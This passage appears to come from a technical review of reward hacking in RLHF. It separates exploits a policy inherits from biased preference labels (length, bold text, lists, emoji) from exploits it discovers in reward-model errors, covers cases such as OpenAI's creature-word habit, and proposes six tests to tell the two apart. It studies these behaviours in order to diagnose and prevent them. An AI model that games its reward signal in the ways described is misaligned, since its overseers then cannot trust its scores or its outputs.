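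The reward models relied on length more than expected from how often the labels favored the longer answer. The WebGPT labels favored longer answers the least, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. That model ordered only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly and had low confidence on most of its training pairs. The pairs it ordered confidently tended to be those where the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. This fits the earlier explanation that a model relies on a spurious feature when it cannot measure quality well.

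Singhal and colleagues tested whether the data caused the length bias by removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. This is strong evidence that the bias toward longer answers on Stack was inherited from the labels.

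Balancing worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, perhaps because longer answers still shared other features with the winners. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model also lost most of its ability to predict preferences, and its accuracy fell to 52.6%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO scored 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for length cannot fully explain these results. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD than training on the formula did, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

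### A planted preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues planted the bias in their experiment, so its origin is known. They removed every response with the target format from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the winner had bold text or a list and the loser was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

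| Planted pairs, as a share of the base data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base data started with 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. They can still have a large effect because nothing else in the data shows how to value the format, and because even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between otherwise identical answers.

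To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. They started from a Llama 3 8B model that rarely used bold text. In the run they call offline DPO, this model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and they trained it on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. A second run split the prompts into three rounds, and the updated policy wrote the answers for each round. A third run used PPO.

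| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

All three methods exploited the planted preference, but the two that kept sampling from the updated policy used bold text far more often than the third. The exploit was inherited, because the preference data marked formatted answers as winners, and online training amplified it.

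The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The one-round run is not offline in the usual sense, because the starting model wrote the responses and the biased reward model labelled them. No run applied DPO directly to the original and planted pairs. The methods also limited drift differently. The three-round run replaced its reference policy after every round. If each round reached its optimum, three rounds with the same reward and $\beta=0.1$ would change the policy as much as one round with $\beta=0.033$. PPO began with a KL coefficient of only 0.01.

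Despite the increase in formatting, the three-round model had the highest win rate on the benchmark. However, the benchmark's GPT-4 judge also tends to favour bold text, and the win rate is corrected only for length. Scores on mathematics and coding tests changed little. The experiment therefore shows that the formatting bias grew, but not that overall quality fell.

Best-of-$n$ sampling exploited the same reward model, but less strongly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a different starting model, which already formatted many of its answers. Taking the highest-scoring of 256 answers instead of a single answer raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

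The reward model with no planted pairs also favoured bold text slightly, at 57.5%, even though its preference data contained no bold text. If it had no real preference, a result this high would occur about 2% of the time. The preference may have come from the language model it was built on. A policy that used bold text to raise its reward would then be exploiting an error that didn't come from the preference data. The same habit could therefore be an inherited exploit with one dataset and a discovered exploit with another.

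The effect can be large even without a planted bias. Zhang and colleagues report results for a model that other researchers trained in rounds from the same starting point, using a reward model whose training data lacked the planted pairs. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the models trained on the planted preference.

### Cautious offline training before online training

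Developers often train offline first and online afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that a large $\beta$ in the offline stage makes the online stage less safe, even though it keeps the policy near responses covered by the reward model's training data.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. Exact-answer accuracy served as the true reward. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31.1 at $\beta=0.310$, 43.0 at $\beta=1.000$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.379$.

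The three results are in increasing order, but this would happen by chance one time in six if $\beta$ had no effect, so a rank test on them cannot give the p-value below 0.05 that the paper reports. Sahoo and colleagues recommend a safe value of $\beta$ using a power law with three free constants, fitted to three data points. They acknowledge that its perfect fit is therefore not evidence for the power law.

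The damage measure may also have produced the pattern. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For the smallest $\beta$, the difference fell as low as −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001. Any later correct answer would make the difference hugely negative, so that point would add nothing to the damage total, regardless of the proxy reward.

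Sahoo and colleagues interpret the mostly negative differences as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. But under their definition, a negative difference means that accuracy grew more than the proxy reward relative to where each started, which is the opposite of reward hacking.

Their proposed mechanism also has problems. They argue that a large $\beta$ reduces the entropy, or variety, of the policy's responses, leaving online training fewer ways to improve. But measured entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three models. They also derive in their appendix that entropy rises with $\beta$, which contradicts the proposition they are trying to prove. For example, if the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy's entropy is 0.16 at $\beta=0.310$ and 0.67 at $\beta=2.379$, because a stronger penalty keeps the policy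 closer to an even split.

Other measurements only partly fit the theory. The three reward models disagreed more about responses from policies with larger $\beta$, as the theory predicts. But those responses were closer to the reward models' training data rather than further from it. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ affected both the offline and online stages.

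The starting policy can affect which exploits online training finds, as the experiments with altered puzzle tests and empty answers showed. But *Pessimism's Paradox* provides little evidence that cautious offline training makes reward hacking worse. A better test would keep the online penalty fixed, repeat each run several times, and report accuracy and proxy reward separately.

### Which kind dominates in each regime

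The evidence is stronger for inherited exploits than for discovered ones, partly because researchers can add a bias to the preference data or remove one and measure the effect. No comparable experiment covered here introduces an error outside the preference data and measures its effect under both offline and online training. The table therefore separates online training near the original data from online training far from it, where the reward model is less reliable but the origin of an exploit is usually unknown.

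| Regime | Kinds of failure possible | Kind that dominates on present evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training on fixed pairs | Inherited exploits, offline extrapolation | Inherited exploits where the labels contain a clear bias; extrapolation probably matters more with long training or a small $\beta$ | Moderate for each failure, weak for their relative importance |
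| Online training near the original data | Inherited exploits, discovered exploits | Inherited exploits, especially length and formatting | Moderate: balancing the data reversed the growth in length on Stack but not on RLCD |
| Online training far from the original data | Inherited exploits, discovered exploits | Probably discovered exploits | Weak: reward models become less accurate there, but few studies trace the resulting behaviour to its source |
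| Training in rounds with one reward model | Inherited exploits, discovered exploits, and extrapolation within a round | Inherited exploits, which can grow from round to round | Limited: the planted-bias experiment also changed the reference policy each round |

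## How a discovered exploit enters the next dataset

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an earlier model wrote. If the earlier model discovered an exploit during online training, that text contains the exploit, and the new model can inherit it without training against a live reward model.

### Copying and selection

Suppose online training has pushed the support assistant to open 5% of its answers with "Splendid". The company saves a random sample of the assistant's answers and fine-tunes its next model to imitate them. Imitation doesn't make the habit more common, so the next model will also open about 5% of its answers that way.

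Selection can make it more common. Many developers save only best-of-$n$ answers. If $n$ is eight and a "Splendid" answer always beats the rest, the share of saved answers with that opening is

$$1-(1-0.05)^8\approx 34\%$$

A model that imitates these answers uses the opening 34% of the time, and a second round of the same procedure raises the share to 96%.

Even a small inherited share matters if online training follows, as in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiments, because the new model samples the exploit from the start.

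### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread across several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

The first clue was that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

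The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

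Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also spread to responses without them. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Changing a weight shared by the two settings would have this effect. If the change tripled the odds of a creature metaphor, a 1% rate under Nerdy would rise to about 3%, and a 0.01% rate elsewhere would rise to about 0.03%.

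The habit could then spread to later models because OpenAI reuses responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

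The policy probably discovered the exploit when training under Nerdy reinforced creature metaphors. But OpenAI does not say how it built the Nerdy reward. If people or a model had supplied examples of nerdy writing full of goblins, the policy inherited the habit even at this stage. The habit then spread to other instructions within the same run through generalization, which needed no new dataset. The clearest case of inheritance began when responses containing the creature words entered the fine-tuning data.

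GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence for that last step than it seems, because it began training before OpenAI had found the cause. The faulty reward may still have been active during part of that training, even though the model launched without the personality. To separate the effects of the reward and the creature examples, OpenAI could train two models, each with one but not the other.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures then fell in GPT-5.4's traffic. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the creature metaphors but doesn't remove the habit from the model.

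### Answers that grow longer each round

A habit can also grow when the same reward model labels every round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model in three rounds of DPO. The first round used existing responses. In the next two, the latest model generated pairs of answers and a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model selected the preferred answer in each pair. The table compares the resulting model with a version trained with a length penalty in the second and third rounds. Lengths are in characters.

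| Training | Average length | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | about 2,100 | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| DPO, three rounds | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| DPO, three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers became four times as long as the original model's, and some contained meaningless repetition. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose sharply, but scores on the other two benchmarks fell between the first and third rounds. Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference, as in the planted bold-text experiment.

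*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the same model as policy and labeller. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, and DPO trained the next version on the resulting preference pairs. Over three versions, the average response length grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, though the paper notes that length may have contributed.

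The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, so better average agreement did not stop the growth in length.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer version of the loop, in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already gives it. With $\beta=1$ and the latest model as the reference, each round squares the odds between two responses. If one response starts at 60% and the other at 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds. This helps if the more likely response is the better one, but if an earlier run made a bad response more likely, the loop entrenches it.

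### Who labels the new responses

Suppose half of the answers from the company's assistant now open with "Splendid", and the company collects new pairs from this assistant. In half of the pairs, only one answer has the opening, so the labels can show how much it helps or hurts an answer. The table shows what a new reward model would learn from those pairs if the answers were otherwise equally good.

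| Labeller | How often the "Splendid" answer wins | Bonus the new reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who ignore the word | 50% | 0 points |
| Annotators who slightly like it | 60% | 0.4 points |
| The old reward model, with its 3-point error | 95% | 3 points |

Annotators correct the error if they ignore the word "Splendid", but preserve a smaller version of it if they like the word. If the old reward model labels the pairs instead, the next model inherits the error through those labels. The 95% figure is based on labels assigned with Bradley-Terry probabilities. In practice, developers usually mark the higher-scoring answer as the winner, so the answer with "Splendid" would win every time and the labels would put no upper limit on the word's bonus. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on pairs that no psychologist had compared, and hacking continued.

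A bonus of zero does not remove the habit either, because it only stops rewarding the word. If the next round starts from the current assistant and measures drift from there, half of the answers may still open with "Splendid". To remove the habit, the company would have to restart from an older model or collect labels that count against the word.

Annotators may have no reason to provide such labels. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. As with "Okay", the problem is repetition across many answers, which annotators cannot see when they compare only two.

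### Retraining on correct labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much fresh labels help when the labeller is right by definition. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

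In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

Pooling the pairs from every round worked best, but it also gave the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first. Proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also improved clearly over the first round, so both the freshness and the number of labels helped.

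The starting point of each policy mattered just as much, and restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model gave the best results. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. An exploit can therefore reach the next round through the policy's weights, even when the new labels are correct.

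*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) shortens the interval between labels much further. For each batch of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses per prompt, a simulated human compares two of them, and the reward model is updated before the policy. The paper reports that earlier online methods eventually collapsed. Its own method relied on both the fresh labels and an additional term, an "affirmative nudge".

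Even when the labels are correct, the reward model must also be able to fit them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) trained a small reward network on exact values of the true reward, keeping only the 50 most recent samples. The policy first approached the best action and then drifted away from it. This collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often did much better.

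One proposed remedy adjusts a response's score by how much the latest retraining changed it. If retraining cuts the score of a "Splendid" answer from 3.0 to 2.5, the method subtracts a multiple of that half-point drop, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, a judge preferred the corrected model's answer in 242 cases and the standard model's in 201, with 374 ties. A version that computed the correction from the true preferences won 440 to 256, but developers do not have those preferences.

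### When better answers carry the habit

Labellers can pass an exploit into the next dataset even if they have no bias toward it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human annotators, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

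When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the good responses contained the word, and both PPO and DPO raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. When Hahm and colleagues made responses with and without the word equally good, best-of-$n$ sampling no longer increased the share.

The pairs also affected models that had never learned this pattern. A reward model trained on the pairs raised the share from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model, measured at the point in training with the highest win rate.

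Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and the word, and did not settle whether it also arises in ordinary training. Training in rounds could create it by accident. Suppose the company's new assistant explains fixes more clearly than the old one and also opens with "Splendid". If the company pools answers from both, annotators who care only about clarity will usually choose the "Splendid" answer. A reward model that measures clarity poorly will then assign some reward to the word itself.

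Relabelling helped only slowly in their experiment. In each round, they collected pairs from the best policy so far, added them to the old data, retrained the reward model and restarted training from the initial policy. Use of the word grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. This growth was largely suppressed only in the fifth round, and by then the win rate was also improving more slowly.

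The delay occurred because few of the new pairs were informative. If a share $p$ of responses has a feature, two independent responses differ on it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50% but only about 2% when $p$ is 99%. Once nearly every response mentioned "AI", new labels could provide almost no information about the word, and mainly diluted the older pairs that favoured it. Labels are therefore most useful while an exploit is still spreading.

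### Fifteen rounds in a deployed product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. Human annotators compared new responses throughout, and Meta retrained its reward models on the growing dataset.

The old reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 50% to 51% of pairs in the next three batches of live conversations, which is about chance. Reward models trained on those batches reached 63% to 67%.

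Version 12 failed despite fresh labels. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues reduced it in later versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the data mix, so the correction depended on people noticing the increase.

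They also found that users' thumbs-up reactions are biased toward the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. They therefore used a model of these reactions only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning, not in reinforcement learning. This limits the bias, but some of it still enters the next dataset.

Prompts can also carry a habit forward, because in chat training they include earlier conversation turns, many written by an earlier version of the model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copied and amplified the style of earlier turns. The experiment does not rule out that the reward model also favoured an excited tone, which emojis usually accompany. To reduce overused phrases such as "OMG",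 they cleaned both the fine-tuning answers and the prompts for online training, and the phrases became 60% less common in live traffic.

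## Tests that tell an inherited exploit from a discovered one

A proxy reward that rises while the gold reward falls shows that training has gone wrong, but not whether the policy inherited an exploit or discovered one. Suppose the support assistant's score goes up by one point while customers solve fewer problems. The policy may have gained that point with padding that annotators liked, or by opening with "Splendid", which no annotator ever saw. Both exploits produce the same two curves, and offline runs can produce them too, with the implicit reward as the proxy.

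The timing of the decline does little to distinguish inherited exploits from discovered ones. Rare behaviours spread slowly at first whatever the source of their reward, so a behaviour that becomes common late and suddenly can still come from a preference in the labels.

The choice of gold measure can also hide inherited exploits. If the gold model learned from the same annotators as the proxy, an inherited preference for length may raise both rewards. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference pairs and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those pairs. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking.

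Six methods test directly for whether an exploit was inherited or discovered. Three need only existing data and models, two need new training runs, and one needs people.

### Test 1: the feature's link to winning

Collect the preference pairs whose answers differ in the feature, and count how often the answer with more of it won. Then repeat the count with other features held fixed. With one or two other features, matching is enough: use only pairs in which both router fixes are correct and equally clear. With more, fit a logistic regression to the labels,

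$$\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}=w_s D_s+\sum_j w_j D_j$$

where $D_s$ is the difference between the two answers in the suspect feature and each $D_j$ is their difference in another feature. The weight $w_s$ is the suspect feature's own link to winning, in points of reward.

Suppose the longer answer wins 61% of all pairs. If it wins only 50% of the pairs in which both answers are equally clear, annotators were choosing clarity, and longer answers tended to be clearer. If it still wins 61% of those pairs, annotators probably liked length itself. For discovered exploits and offline extrapolation, the data should show no link between the exploited feature and annotators' preferences, often because the feature hardly occurs there.

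When a feature is rare in the preference data, failing to find a link between it and the preference labels is weak evidence that there is none. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% by two standard errors takes about 100 pairs, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500.

The regression can also find a link between length and preference that annotators never made, because some of the weight on clarity shifts to length when clarity is measured noisily, as also happens in a policy. A reward model that cannot detect clarity will learn something closer to the raw count, so both the count and the regression estimate are worth keeping.

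### Test 2: matched responses inside and outside the data's range

The second test asks whether the learned reward responds to the feature alone. Take a set of answers, change only the feature, and compare the scores of the two versions. *Selective Tie Learning* uses pairs of this kind to measure a policy's reliance on spurious features. It averages the squared margins over $N$ pairs,

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n^2$$

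where $m_n$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two versions. Squaring stops opposite signs from cancelling. If bold text gains one point on half of the prompts and loses one on the rest, the average margin is zero but $E$ is 1. For a diagnosis the signs matter too, so the plain average should go alongside.

The versions should cover values both inside and outside the range in the data. The company's pairs have answers of up to 300 words, so that could mean padding the same fix to 100, 200 and 300 words, then to 600 and 2,000. An inherited exploit should earn a bonus at lengths up to 300 words, while a bonus that starts only above 300 suggests a discovered exploit.

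The size of the length bonus also helps distinguish the two. If longer answers win 61% of the labeled comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of $\log(0.61/0.39)\approx 0.45$ points. A reward model that gives the longer answer an extra 0.5 points roughly agrees with the labels. If it gives an extra three points, the labels may explain why the model favors longer answers, but not how strongly.

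With a DPO policy, this test is partly circular, because the implicit reward tends to be high for whatever the policy has learned to write more often. A separate reward model fitted to the same pairs avoids the problem. If that model doesn't score the behaviour higher, offline extrapolation becomes a more likely explanation.

Editing an answer may change more than the feature being tested. Padding can introduce mistakes, and any inserted word makes the text a little unusual. A control edit helps separate these effects. If adding "Splendid" raises the score by three points and adding "Certainly" raises it by 0.1, the bonus comes from the word "Splendid" rather than from inserting a word.

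A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. In the story-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, the share of reasoning traces containing the name of the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. The reward model scored only the finished stories, so the habit probably spread alongside other changes that raised the reward.

### Test 3: offline training on the same pairs

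Offline DPO doesn't use a live reward model, so it can't exploit one's errors and can serve as a control. An investigator can train several DPO models from the same reference policy on the original preference pairs, then count how often the behaviour appears in a few thousand answers from each. An inherited exploit should appear in most of the models, though perhaps less often than in online training. A discovered exploit should stay as rare as it was in the reference policy. Extrapolation beyond the preference data can also produce the behaviour, but its frequency may then vary a lot between models.

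The runs have to move far enough from the reference policy. If the online policy reached a KL divergence of 50 and the offline one stopped at 2, the absence of a behaviour offline doesn't show that the online run discovered it. The offline run also has to use the original preference pairs, because pairs labelled by the live reward model would carry that model's errors into it.

This test can miss rare preferences. If a phrase separates the two answers in only 60 of 30,000 pairs, each pass through the data trains the model directly on that difference only 60 times. A short DPO run may therefore barely change how often the model uses the phrase, even though annotators favoured it.

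When the behaviour does appear offline, retraining with labels chosen by coin flip helps to explain it. If the behaviour disappears, the original labels favoured it, either directly or through something correlated with it. If it still spreads, the likelier cause is drift that the loss doesn't prevent.

### Test 4: new reward models from new seeds, data and bases

Fitting the reward model again shows which of its errors depend on the details of one fit. Write the score that reward model $k$ gives an answer as

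$$r_k(x,y)=V(x,y)+S(x,y)+E_k(x,y)$$

where $V$ is true quality, $S$ is an error that all the reward models share and $E_k$ is an error of model $k$ alone. Averaging $K$ models divides the variance of the individual errors by $K$ if they are independent. It leaves $S$ as it was.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from such a group, called an ensemble: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies all three to a "Splendid" answer whose true quality is zero, subtracting half the variance in the third.

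| Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three rules reduce an error made by one model, and none of them reduces an error made by all five.

Coste and colleagues trained their five reward models from the same base model on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In the main experiment, each reward model had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of those labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

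With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while plain averaging still overoptimized on noisy labels. Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

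These results show that many errors change when only the seed changes. But apart from the random flips, the labels matched the gold model's scores, so the experiment contained no systematic annotator bias and could not test whether the ensemble would detect it.

Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the base model, and they used real preference data for two of their three tasks. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

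Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 candidate answers was best more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top picks higher scores than models from other runs did, so part of their error came from the base model they shared.

Ensembles benefited from the extra variety of separately pretrained bases. In best-of-$n$ sampling on summaries, single reward models averaged a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. An ensemble of five models with a shared base reached 87.3%, and one of five models with separately pretrained bases reached 90%.

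Even in the more varied ensemble, the members shared some errors. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data contained lists. After online training, roughly half of the answers from the ensemble's policy contained lists, as did roughly half of those from the policies of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

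The labels clearly explain the direction of the change in length, though perhaps not its size. The source of the lists is less clear. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, which is evidence against a direct preference for them, though annotators may have favoured lists among answers of equal quality. All five base models had also been trained on the same web text, C4, which could have given them a shared bias toward lists. Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their data. Agreement between refits therefore doesn't prove that the error came from the labels.

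More recent work strengthens the case for changing the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer and compared the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The rankings showed systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data.

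| What changes between fits | Errors that may disappear | Errors that usually remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of initialization and data order | Patterns in the labels, errors from the base |
| Random half of the data | Chance patterns in a few pairs | Widespread patterns in the labels, errors from the base |
| Base model from another family | Errors from the base | Widespread patterns in the labels, errors common to many bases |

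Changing the training data between reward models can make a weakly inherited preference look like an accident of one training run. If the dataset is split at random, the phrase that won 36 of its 60 pairs might win 20 of 30 in one half and 16 of 30 in the other. Reward models trained on the two halves would learn bonuses of 0.69 and 0.13 points for the phrase, even though both halves came from the same dataset.

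Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of their parameters are less useful for this test, because their members also share any errors of the base. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including reward models with one shared network and several output layers, and models that differ only in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, they added new pairs instead of changing the seed or base, so the new exploits that followed do not show where the old ones came from.

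If a behaviour persists through every refit of the reward model, the most direct check is to balance the preference data for that behaviour, as Singhal and colleagues did for length, and refit with the same base model and seed. If the reward model's bonus for the behaviour disappears, the bonus came from the pattern in the data.

### Test 5: new annotators and edited outputs

None of the tests so far shows that the behaviour is bad. To show this, people have to compare the policy's own outputs with versions that lack the feature, in random order and without knowing which is which.

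It helps to have two groups judge the responses. The first, recruited and instructed like the original annotators, shows what the labels would have rewarded. The second, made up of careful judges such as technicians who try the fix on a real router, shows what helps the customer. If the first group likes padding and the second doesn't, the labels were probably biased toward it. If neither group likes "Splendid", annotator bias is a poor explanation for its spread. If both groups like a feature, it may not be an exploit.

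If both groups are indifferent, the result is harder to interpret. The reward model may have used length as a proxy for clarity, even though annotators never cared about length itself. The exploit would still be inherited, but only the raw count in test 1 would show it.

Single comparisons also miss habits that annoy people through repetition, as with "Okay", so judges can compare sets of ten answers instead. Individual votes are noisy. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60% to 75%. With 400 independent votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

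### Test 6: distance from the reward model's training data

Record the reward model's internal features for held-out answers from its training data, for policy outputs that show the exploit, and for other outputs of the same policy. The last group matters because training shifts all of the policy's answers, not only the bad ones. A common measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

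where $h$ is an answer's feature vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training answers. It counts each shift in units of normal variation. If two features vary independently, a shift of 10 counts as 1 along a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and as 10 along a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

Many inherited exploits should lie close to the training data. Discovered exploits should lie far from it, and so should answers that became common through offline extrapolation. An unusually good answer can also be far from anything that annotators compared, so distance does not by itself indicate an error.

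In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this distance to detect reward hacking. Their reward model passes each answer through a layer that keeps information about preference and discards much of the rest. They flag an answer if they expect fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers to lie that far out. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

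The 1% threshold sets the false alarm rate on answers like the starting policy's, if their features are roughly normally distributed. It does not measure the share of flagged answers that are hacked. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking, so a company cannot simply apply the method to its existing reward model.

The detector also doesn't separate inherited exploits from discovered ones. It measures distance from the starting policy's answers, not from the preference pairs. In the main experiments, the starting policies learned from ShareGPT conversations, while the reward models learned from Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 also checked for excessive caution and wordiness, both of which a policy could inherit from labels.

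*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the trained policy and does not need its reward model. It fits a new reward that picks out the trained policy's answer from a group in which the starting policy wrote all the others. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into simpler features, then splits that reward into parts. A part counts as suspicious if it adds reward on known hacked examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

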